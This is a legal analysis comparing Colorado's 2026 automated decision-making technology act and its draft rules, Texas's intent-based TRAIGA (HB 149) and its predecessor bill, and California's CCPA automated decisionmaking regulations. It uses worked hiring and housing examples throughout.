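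The 2024 act had a similar exclusion for chatbots, but it required a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content and lapsed whenever the chatbot contributed to a listed decision. The 2026 exclusion instead requires a policy that forbids the use that would otherwise bring the technology under the act, and it has no clause ending the exclusion if a customer ignores that policy.

Suppose a recruiter pastes an applicant's résumé into a consumer chatbot, asks for a score out of 100, and rejects the applicant because the score is 41, although the chatbot's terms forbid this use. Whether the act applies may depend on a phrase in the first condition, which refers to technology "intended by a person" for a consequential decision. If "a person" includes the recruiter, the exclusion does not apply and the employer has deployed ADMT. If it means only the company that offers the chatbot, the technology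 stays outside the act, and the applicant has no right under it to an explanation or a human review.

The second reading has a perverse result. A recruiter who broke the use policy would free the employer from its duties to the applicant, even though the policy is an agreement between the recruiter and the chatbot company that the applicant has probably never seen. The first reading fits the act's purpose better, and "a person" is broad enough to include a customer. But it makes the exclusion nearly useless to a deployer, because anyone who uses a chatbot to make a decision presumably intends to. The definitions in the August draft do not settle which reading is correct.

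Before the attorney general's office drafted its rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay raised a related problem with the exclusion for summaries. In *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), they wanted the office to make clear that a score from ChatGPT counts if someone uses it in a decision, even though ChatGPT doesn't usually produce scores. Such a rule would also help with the chat exclusion.

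To meet the conditions, xAI might need to widen the ban in its consumer terms for Grok, the model at issue in its lawsuit. Those terms ban high-stakes automated decisions, but the act requires a ban on using the content in any consequential decision, including one that a person makes after reading it. The business version would have more trouble meeting the conditions, since its terms contain no express ban and xAI was pursuing lenders and insurers as customers.

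A developer whose product does not qualify for the chat exclusion has duties only toward some customers. It must supply documentation for a use only if it marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the ADMT to materially influence a consequential decision. Another subsection also applies these duties when a developer learns that customers are using its product to make such decisions, but only if they are doing so "in a manner consistent with the intended and contracted uses". A developer that knows thousands of recruiters are misusing its model therefore has no duties to them under this section and does not have to stop them.

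This is close to BSA's 2024 proposal to make coverage depend on a system's intended purpose. The legislature adopted the idea for developers but generally left deployers responsible for how they actually use a system. An employer that scores applicants with a tool sold for writing marketing copy can still be a deployer, unless the chat exclusion applies.

Many hiring products use a general-purpose model as a component. The vendor that sells the hiring product is a developer. The company that trained the model is also a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for the model to be part of covered ADMT, but not if the vendor built the model in without that company's actual knowledge. The draft rules would require the vendor to collect any documentation its suppliers had to create and pass it on to customers. If the model company had no duty to create documentation, the vendor would have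 none to collect.

A developer's documentation must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. The developer must also tell customers about material updates. Nobody has to test for bias, which gives developers a reason not to test, because a developer that has never tested its product will know of fewer limitations to disclose. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the attorney general's office invited comments on whether a developer should have to disclose its test results or state that it had done no tests.

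### Who answers for discrimination

Section 6-1-1707 relies on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, under which a developer or deployer may be liable when covered ADMT materially influences a consequential decision. The section doesn't define discrimination itself, so those laws determine whether a plaintiff must prove disparate treatment or may rely on disparate impact. It also drops the exception for efforts to increase diversity, the part of the 2024 definition that xAI attacked most directly.

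The section adds a way to divide fault. Suppose one of the older applicants from the Denver résumé example wins $100,000 in court, and the court finds the software vendor 60 percent at fault and the employer 40 percent. The act makes the vendor liable for $60,000 and the employer for $40,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant can collect the vendor's share from the employer only if existing law allows it.

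A developer is liable only if the employer used its product in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The employer remains responsible for its own conduct even if it used the product in some other way. An employer's contractual promise to cover a developer's damages for the developer's own discriminatory conduct is void, unless the employer misused the product and the developer supplied the documents that the act requires.

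Courts will have to decide whether the section lets an applicant sue a vendor that could not be sued under older law. The section says a developer "may be held liable", which seems to create new liability for companies that do not employ the people their software scores. But the act also says twice that it creates no new private right of action. A vendor would argue that a plaintiff must first have a claim against it under existing law, and that the section only determines how the damages are then divided.

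The 2024 act would have required the Denver employer to look for the pattern before anyone sued. Under the 2026 rewrite, the 260 applicants whose résumés the recruiter never opened would each receive a notice and could request a review. If the final rules follow the August draft, each notice would also include the applicant's score and the main reasons for the decision. It wouldn't have to include the fact that older applicants advanced at two-fifths the rate of younger ones, because the draft permits companies to share overall statistics but doesn't require it.

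### Two standards for "materially influence"

An applicant receives something under the act only if the output materially influenced the decision. The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify the phrase with presumptions and examples, and in August his office published two possible standards. Both contain the same presumption, but they differ on how a company can rebut it.

The presumption covers any ADMT output that limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation, prediction or other inference. It applies when three things are true:

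- The output concerns the person whom the decision is about.
- The decision-maker reviewed the output before or while deciding, or the output screened what the decision-maker saw.
- The decision is consistent with the output.

*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an analysis by the employment-law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that this fits most résumé-ranking software. The presumption applies if a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

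Standard 1 used "de minimis" in roughly its ordinary sense, to describe an output that had "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. An output did not qualify merely because other considerations mattered more. To rebut the presumption, a company could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it. The company could also point to a documented, consistently applied rule that settled the matter, such as a minimum grade average, or to other persuasive evidence of independent judgment.

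Standard 2 is easier on companies. Under it, an output is de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent considerations played a "significantly larger role". A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information was consistent with the decision. The decision-maker must also have had the authority to decide and enough knowledge of the subject to understand what they were reviewing.

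The phrase "substantial factor" has thus returned with a different meaning. Under the 2024 act, an output needed only to assist in a decision and be capable of changing it. Standard 2 compares the output's weight with everything else in the file. An output could therefore have a real effect on someone's application and still be "de minimis", which is a strange use of the term. In their July comments, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay had supported the statutory definition of "materially influence" as it stood. They also wanted the rules to give examples of consequential decisions and to make clear that a company is not exempt because a human merely approves what the software recommends. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that a tool falls outside the act.

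### A recruiter reads a score and then a file

Suppose a recruiter in Boulder is filling a sales job, and the employer's software gives one applicant 38 out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, spends 20 minutes reading the full file, and rejects the applicant for having no experience selling to businesses. The presumption applies under both standards, because the score was about this applicant, the recruiter read it before deciding, and the rejection is consistent with a score of 38.

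The employer would probably still be covered under Standard 1. The recruiter saw the score first and agreed with it, so the employer can't use the simplest rebuttals. It would need stronger evidence, such as a written requirement of two years' experience in business sales that it had applied to every candidate. Showing that the file mattered more than the score wouldn't be enough.

Under Standard 2, the employer would probably not have to send the applicant an explanation. The recruiter reviewed substantial information apart from the score, and the applicant's missing experience supports the rejection. If the recruiter also understood the job and had authority to advance the applicant anyway, the employer would have all the evidence the standard requires and could treat the score as de minimis. The applicant would then have no right under the act to find out whether the software had misread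 their work history.

The recruiter read the file after seeing the 38, and a low score can make a gap in someone's experience look worse. The employer's records probably won't show whether that happened. Standard 1 addresses this problem by giving credit for a judgment recorded before the score appeared. If the Boulder recruiter had read the file and written "no business sales, reject" before opening the score, the employer would have had a good rebuttal under either standard. An employer could easily set up its software to work in that order, but it has less reason to under Standard 2.

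The result is the same under both standards in two other variations. If the recruiter had rejected the applicant solely because of the score of 38, the employer would be covered. If the software had given the applicant a 90 and the recruiter had still said no, the presumption would not arise, because the decision went against the score.

Standard 2 is also less demanding than the "meaningful human review" that a rejected applicant can request where it is commercially reasonable. The act's definition of that review requires a reviewer who has training, does not default to the software's output, and has enough information to understand the software's limitations. Standard 2 requires independent analysis, authority and knowledge of the subject, but no training in reviewing decisions and no understanding of the tool. A recruiter's first look at a file could therefore meet Standard 2 and take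 the decision outside the act, leaving the applicant unable to request the more demanding review.

In an interim draft dated October 6, the attorney general's office chose Standard 2. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, supports the choice and describes the revised presumption. The presumption still applies when an output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the output matches the outcome. The rebuttals now include consistently applied cut-offs (previously only in Standard 1), independent review of substantial information, and other evidence from the time of the decision.

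### Objections from business and consumer groups

The Chamber still wants to remove the part about matching the outcome. A good reviewer and a good tool will often reach the same conclusion independently, and Crenshaw argues that the presumption treats this correlation as causation and so "penalizes accuracy". The complaint is partly right, because agreement is weak evidence of influence and the statute requires that an output affect the outcome.

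But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The Chamber would make independent review, authority and subject knowledge the standard, and an employer can already offer evidence of all three to rebut the presumption. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to show what a recruiter was thinking, using records that only the employer has. With funding for less than half of one additional employee, his office would not do that often.

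The Chamber also wants confirmation that tools applying fixed rules set by people, such as an income limit, are not covered ADMT. This is harder to reconcile with the text, which covers technology that "uses computation" to produce classifications and doesn't require it to learn or exercise discretion. One of the August examples is a homebuyer-assistance program whose software rejects applicants with incomes above $75,000. A fixed rule can still turn away an eligible family if somebody enters the wrong income, and the right to correct personal data would help that family.

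Other objections concern cost and timing. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft would have companies name each source of the personal data they used, such as a specific data broker, court or employer. The Chamber would prefer categories, such as "public records". It argues that the act requires "types, categories, and sources", and that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. That is a reasonable reading, though "sources" would then add little to "categories". The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. For now, companies have more protection from the federal court order that bars investigations than from that statement.

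Industry prefers to compare Colorado's law with California's privacy regulations, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's test for human involvement, which requires a reviewer to understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Standard 2 brings the two states closer by using much the same considerations to decide whether an output was de minimis, even though Colorado's legislature chose the words "make, guide, or assist".

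EPIC and its allies pushed in the other direction, urging the attorney general in July to read "consequential decision" broadly. Their examples included ranking workers for layoffs, placing students in special education, and deciding who may work remotely, most of which already fit the covered domains. The groups also wanted to include uses that could affect anyone's safety or their mental, emotional or reputational well-being. That would cover harms that involve no denied job or loan, but a rule probably could not go that far. The attorney general may clarify the definition, but a court could strike down a rule that added an eighth domain.

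After the hearing on October 26, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would still let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Boulder example partly supports her concern, because an employer could avoid explaining a low score by having a recruiter read the file afterward.

### Whether the rules are final

The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. His January 1 deadline applies only to the rules on notices and consumer rights. The rule on "materially influence" is optional, and the version in the interim draft could still change.

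The rule may also be open to challenge because of what looks like a numbering mistake. The legislature made three subsections of the act effective immediately. Two of them require rules on notices and consumer rights. The third, 6-1-1706(6), is about joining parties to a lawsuit. The power to define "materially influence" is in the subsection just before it, which doesn't take effect until January 1. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* also cites as legal authority the rulemaking section of the 2024 act and the department's general power to make consumer-protection rules. Either may be enough. If a court disagreed, the department could adopt the same rule again after January 1, but until then companies would have only the statute's words "non-de minimis factor" to go by.

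## Texas: from high-risk systems to intent to discriminate

Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione gave up his original definitions in less than three months, while Colorado took two years. Capriglione, a Republican, belonged to the same network of legislators as Colorado's Senator Rodriguez. He introduced House Bill 1709 just before Christmas 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and replaced it the following March with House Bill 149. Both bills were called the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. House Bill 1709 would have regulated decisions about people, much as Colorado's 2024 act did. House Bill 149, which became law, mostly bans developing or using AI with certain intentions.

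### The first bill: Colorado's terms with a harder test

Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* defined a high-risk system as "any artificial intelligence system that is a substantial factor to a consequential decision". The bill listed 13 subjects for consequential decisions, compared with Colorado's eight. It added criminal sentencing and parole, utilities, transportation, voting, and "constitutionally protected services or products", a category it did not explain.

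The role test was much harder to meet than Colorado's. An output was a substantial factor only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it was "weighed more heavily than any other factor". Suppose a lender gave an AI score 30 percent of the weight in its decisions, and income and credit history 35 percent each. The score could decide a close application, but it would not have been a substantial factor. Capriglione kept the name of the middle threshold, "substantial factor", but defined it in a way that was close to the highest threshold, "controlling factor".

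He had also narrowed the harm test before filing. A 2024 draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, used Colorado's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The filed bill defined algorithmic discrimination as occurring when a system "creates an unlawful discrimination of a protected classification" under state or federal law. That wording didn't require intent, because federal employment and housing laws already prohibit some disparate impacts.

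The definition of "consumer" also caused a problem, which remained in the second bill. A consequential decision had to affect a consumer, defined as a Texas resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and not in a commercial or employment one. An employer could therefore have argued that job applicants were not consumers, even though employment was on the list of subjects.

The bill's duty of care, developer documentation and yearly impact assessment requirements largely followed Colorado's. Capriglione extended the duty of care to distributors and required deployers to stop using any system they knew to be out of compliance. Fines for failing to fix a violation ranged from $50,000 to $100,000. The bill exempted every small business as defined by the US Small Business Administration, whose size limits in some industries allow several hundred employees.

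Despite that exemption, free-market groups opposed the bill, calling it a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. The Trump administration's preference for light regulation strengthened their case. Capriglione at first defended the bill, citing "algorithmic biases" among the reasons Texans might want accountability.

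### What the second bill changed

Capriglione filed the replacement, *H.B. No. 149*, on March 14, 2025. As filed, the bill did not define a high-risk system, a consequential decision or algorithmic discrimination. It prohibited developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". The next sentence read, "Disparate impact alone is not sufficient to show intent to discriminate."

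The filed version of the bill dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. As MultiState pointed out, nobody would have to check whether a system was producing discriminatory effects. That version still let consumers appeal AI decisions that hurt their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, but legislators removed the right to appeal before passing the bill.

The House approved the bill 146 to 3 in April and the Senate approved an amended version 31 to 0 in May. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

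### What the act prohibits

The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, uses the same broad definition of AI as most state bills. Whether it applies depends on who built or used the system and why, not on a list of subjects.

| Prohibited purpose | Who must comply | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or other self-harm, violence or crime | Any developer or deployer | Intentionally aiming to encourage it |
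| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Any developer or deployer | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Any developer or deployer, with exemptions for insurance and banking | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Any developer or distributor | Sole intent |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system poses as a child | Any developer or distributor | Intentional development or distribution |
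| Social scoring | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score that leads, or may lead, to unfair treatment or a violation of rights |
| Identifying a person from biometric data or images gathered online | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person, without consent and in violation of the person's rights |

The first prohibition covers a chatbot designed to push people toward suicide, which few companies would build. A company is more likely to design a chatbot to keep people talking, and then find that it has agreed with a suicidal user. That company, however careless, did not aim to encourage self-harm, so the prohibition would not cover it. HB 1709 would have come closer to covering it, because its ban on manipulative techniques applied to those with "the objective or the effect" of distorting someone's behavior and causing significant harm.

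The act does little about the hospital break-in either, even though no subject test excludes it. The intruder had already decided to commit a crime, and the company that made the AI model did not intend to encourage one.

The discrimination section applies only to conduct that would violate some other state or federal law, so it adds little to employers' existing obligations. It may add more for software vendors, which earlier employment laws don't always cover. A vendor that built a tool to help employers turn away older workers could face penalties for developing it.

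Social scoring means rating people on their behavior or personal characteristics. For example, a city housing office might mark down applicants for unrelated things they posted online. HB 1709 would have banned the practice for everyone, but the ban in the final act applies only to government. The act's definition of a governmental entity excludes public universities and hospital districts, so a state university could rate its students this way without violating the section.

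Private companies still have to follow an older Texas statute on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face geometry. A violation of that statute is now also a violation of the AI act. But at the same time, legislators loosened the older statute by exempting the use of biometric identifiers to train AI, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

Government agencies must also tell people when they are interacting with AI, and health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The duty to tell patients is one of the few in the act that a private business could breach by accident.

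### The "sole intent" amendment

The section on constitutional rights replaced a provision in HB 149 as filed that barred online services from using AI to remove, demonetize or otherwise restrict users because of their political speech. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected that the original provision reopened a dispute over content moderation that NetChoice had already taken to the Supreme Court. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, complained that the bill treated political viewpoint as a protected class.

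Capriglione offered two amendments on the House floor, according to *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate*. One of them, whose text is in the Texas Legislature's records, replaced more than a page of the bill with a single sentence. That sentence bars anyone from developing or deploying AI "with the sole intent" that it infringe, restrict or otherwise impair someone's constitutional rights. The amendment presumably removed the viewpoint section, since that section does not appear in the final act.

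The word "sole" makes the prohibition very easy to avoid. A sheriff's office that used AI to identify the organizers of a lawful protest and keep them away from it would seem to violate the section, but if it also used the results to plan road closures, it could argue that suppressing the protest was not its only intent. A private company seems very unlikely to lose such a case, because it could also argue that it had infringed no constitutional right. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, and by its own terms, the section creates no new rights.

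HB 1709 would also have prohibited any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, which could have covered most image generators. The final act, HB 149, covers only systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing such material. A company whose app removes the clothes from photographs of real people could argue that this was not its sole intent because customers also use the app for lawful edits. The filed version of HB 149 directed courts to consider the system's marketing and terms of use. The final version omits that instruction, though a court could presumably still consider both.

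A separate 2025 statute made it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute intimate deepfakes without consent, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a Texas chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin.

### Exemptions and defenses

The discrimination section exempts insurers and the developers that supply them with AI if they are subject to statutes on unfair insurance practices. A federally insured bank counts as compliant if it follows banking laws. The act also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI, so Houston cannot require landlords or employers to test for bias, a requirement the state chose not to impose.

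A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. If a recruiter told a general-purpose chatbot to reject every applicant with a Hispanic surname, the recruiter would violate the act, but the chatbot's developer would not. The developer probably wouldn't need this defense, since it didn't intend to discriminate.

A company also has a defense if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through user feedback or testing. Discovery through an internal review counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. As filed, HB 149 also required the company to cure the violation, but the final version mentions only discovery. Under a literal reading, a company could find that its tool broke the law, keep using it, and escape liability, though a court would probably resist that reading. The defense is also an odd fit for offenses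 that depend on intent, because people usually know what they intended without testing. It makes the most sense for a large company that finds out what one of its employees has done.

Another provision presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase seems to be left over from HB 1709.

### The attorney general's powers

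Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149. HB 1709 would have let him demand documents whenever he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. HB 149 instead lets him do so once he receives a complaint through a form on his website. He can then ask for a description of the system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards, and any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The act gave him until September 1, 2026, eight months after it took effect, to put the form online.

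The act lets "a consumer" use the complaint form, and it kept the definition of a consumer that excludes people acting in an employment context. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no right to file a complaint, even though the act prohibits intentional discrimination in hiring. The attorney general could accept the complaint anyway, but an employer might challenge a demand for documents based on that complaint.

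Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice. The company can avoid the lawsuit by fixing the violation, documenting the fix and changing its policies to prevent a repeat. Both bills as filed would also have required the company to notify the affected consumer where feasible. The final act does not, so a tenant might never learn that a landlord had admitted to discriminating and promised to stop.

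The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. Legislators did not define "curable". A continuing violation can add $2,000 to $40,000 a day. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the violator's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

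### A screening model with an unexplained gap

A large Houston landlord uses software to screen 1,000 rental applicants, 500 Black and 500 white. The software rejects 200 of the Black applicants (40 percent) and 100 of the white applicants (20 percent). The vendor trained the software on past tenants' payment records and eviction filings, left out race, and never compared the results by race. Nobody at either company can explain the gap, and no email or setting suggests that anybody wanted it.

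HB 149 applies to both companies, but the attorney general would almost certainly lose. The only evidence is a disparate impact, which the final act calls "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The words "by itself" allow a disparate impact to be used alongside other evidence of intent. For example, if a manager had written to the vendor asking for fewer Black tenants, the rejection rates could help show that the vendor had complied.

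The outcome is less clear if the landlord learned of the gap and kept the software because it reduced unpaid rent. The act does not define intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts applied that standard, the landlord could knowingly keep rejecting Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones without violating the act.

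HB 1709 would have applied to this case because the software's score outweighed every other factor, housing was a listed subject, and the applicants were consumers. The case would have depended on whether the companies had taken reasonable care. The landlord would have had to assess the risk of discrimination every year, and might have found that the software was counting eviction cases that tenants had won and that removing them closed much of the gap. The attorney general would still have had to show that the discrimination was unlawful, which under housing law depends partly on the landlord's reasons.

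The rejected applicants could still sue under the federal Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 case from Texas that the act covers disparate impact. But no applicant could see the pattern from a single rejection.

Federal enforcement of those older laws was about to weaken. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Texas House passed HB 149 the same day, but the Texas wording cannot have come from the order, because the bill Capriglione filed on March 14 already contained the sentence on disparate impact. The order left more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states just as Texas was choosing a law that does not treat disparate impact as a violation.

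### What Texas gained and gave up

The Texas act covers some conduct that Colorado's 2026 act does not. A company that built an AI system to hide job advertisements from older workers could violate the Texas act if the practice was unlawful, but Colorado's act excludes advertising. The Texas act also applies to small businesses, which HB 1709 would have exempted.

Under an intent test, regulators don't have to decide how much a score influenced the person who read it, a question that has taken up much of Colorado's rulemaking. The test also spares companies that meant no harm from producing yearly assessments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian policy group, called the rewrite a "sensible course correction", according to Pluribus News, though he still disliked the provisions on content moderation. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and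 the tech industry* (2025) reported that Senator Charles Schwertner, who sponsored HB 149 in the Senate, described it as a way to allow innovation while protecting people from harm. Fisher Phillips told employers that the bill would not add significant new burdens.

The main objection to the act is that it requires intent. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Pluribus News that the second bill took "a far more minimalist approach" to AI safety and regulation than the first. Under an intent standard, a company that never tests for bias faces less legal risk than one that tests and then has to explain what it did about the results. The act covers AI in every field but excludes accidents, negligence and unexplained bias.

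NetChoice had the opposite worry, that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would expose developers and deployers to liability. It was right that the term is unclear, but the usual standard in discrimination cases is hard for plaintiffs to meet, and the bill's sentence on disparate impact removes the easiest argument for a looser one.

Texas still has some decision-based rules. According to Chambers, a separate 2025 law, SB 1964, requires heightened scrutiny of state government systems that autonomously influence consequential decisions. Another, SB 815, prohibits the agents who review treatment for health insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, and it protects patients regardless of anyone's intent.

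### Enforcement in 2026

Chambers reported in May 2026 that the attorney general had not enforced the act against anyone, and there appear to have been no cases under it as of early December.

HB 149 came closest to being tested on October 23, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and had helped mass shooters. HB 149's first prohibition names those harms, but Paxton did not use it. His two claims rely on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about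 safety* (2026).

Paxton is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, less than the $80,000 minimum for an incurable violation of HB 149. He has not explained why he chose the older law, but his case is easier to make under it. He can try to prove that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, whereas HB 149 would require him to prove that the company aimed to encourage suicide or violence. HB 149 would also have given OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem before he could sue.

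*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton has also asked the court to make OpenAI keep minors off ChatGPT and get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. HB 149 imposes no similar requirements on developers. The article also reports that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose company makes a competing model, Grok, and that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Politics may therefore have influenced the choice of defendant.

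Paxton relied on consumer-protection law before HB 149 existed. In 2024 he reached a settlement with Pieces Technology, which sold generative AI to Texas hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. He didn't need to show that Pieces intended its software to make mistakes. The company agreed to explain its accuracy figures and tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

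A new attorney general will soon decide whether to use the act. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the office in November, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Johnson was a state senator when the Senate passed HB 149 without a dissenting vote, and he introduced two bills on deceptive bots that year. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that he and the incoming governor have promised more regulation and consumer protection. He can look for cases more actively than Paxton did, but he can't use the act against the Houston landlord unless the legislature changes it.

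## California: "significant decisions" made without human involvement

California regulates automated decisions mainly through privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which voters expanded in 2020, requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on how people can learn about, and opt out of, businesses' use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The statute does not define ADMT, so the agency had to decide what the rules would cover. It narrowed their scope twice before its board adopted a final version on July 24, 2025.

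The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's act starts, to comply with the part on ADMT. From then on, a California business that uses ADMT to make a "significant decision" about someone must tell that person beforehand and, unless an exception applies, let them opt out. If the person asks, the business must also explain how the technology produced its output and how the business used it.

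The CCPA mostly covers for-profit companies that have large revenues or handle a lot of personal data, so a public university or a small landlord is usually outside the rules. It defines a consumer as any California resident, including job applicants, employees and independent contractors. The Texas act's definition excludes people acting in an employment context, which creates an obstacle for rejected job applicants that they don't face in California.

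### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The test for the software's role in a decision changed the most. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered software that used computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or to "facilitate" a human one. A property manager who looked at a tenant score before choosing between two applicants would have been using automated decisionmaking technology, even if the score hardly affected the choice.

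A year later, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) required the technology to "substantially facilitate" the decision, which meant that a person used its output as "a key factor". The agency gave two examples involving spreadsheets. A company that used one to run a regression on its best managers' data, and then promoted junior employees with similar traits, would have been using ADMT. A manager who used one to add up scores that colleagues had given each employee would not, because the spreadsheet only organized judgments that people had made.

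| Version | What the technology must do | Subjects of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Make or execute a decision, or facilitate a human one | Finance and lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment and contracting, health care, essential goods or services |
| November 2024 draft | Execute a decision, replace human decision-making, or substantially facilitate it | The same eight |
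| Final regulations | Replace human decision-making or substantially replace it | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment and contracting, health care |

The 2024 wording drew heavy opposition. In February 2025, a bipartisan group of 18 state legislators told the agency that it had no authority to regulate AI, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025). The same month, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that duties such as testing tools for discrimination were "untethered from the agency's limited privacy mandate". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution.

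That spring the board considered several narrower definitions. The narrowest would have covered only technology that replaced human decision-making for a "solely-automated significant decision". On April 4 the board told its staff to narrow the scope, and the revised draft of May 9 used a definition close to another of the options. It covered technology whose output a business uses to make a decision "without human involvement". The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the result as "Cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Newsom had already written that he was pleased with the board's direction.

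According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency chose this definition to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time", make the rules easier for businesses to follow, and bring them closer to privacy laws elsewhere. The agency may revisit the definition later and can do so without waiting for the legislature.

The last of those reasons is only partly right. The law firm Manatt's analysis, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, notes that the new wording resembles European rules on fully automated decisions. But the wording also makes California's rules narrower than the Colorado Privacy Act (an older law, separate from Colorado's AI act), which also governs automated processing that a human reviews or takes part in. As for higher risk, the agency did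 not cite evidence that a score does less damage when an employee sees it first.

### What counts as human involvement

Under the final rules, a technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's role to count as human involvement, that person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
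- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If all three conditions hold, the technology is not ADMT and none of the duties described above apply. If any of them fails, the business is treated as having decided without a human, even if a person was at the screen. The word "substantially" extends "replace" to cover an employee who clicks "approve" without looking into anything.

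California's test concerns what the human reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do. It does not measure how much the software's output influenced the decision, whereas Colorado's 2024 and 2026 acts both depend on the effect an output had, or could have had, on the outcome. A regulator in California can look for training records, log-in times and job descriptions, which are easier to find than evidence of why somebody said no. However, a well-trained reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software can still pass the test.

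The technology test matters less. The agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, and one commenter worried that companies would claim an exemption by calling their software AI. The agency seems clearly correct in its reply that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whether or not it uses AI.

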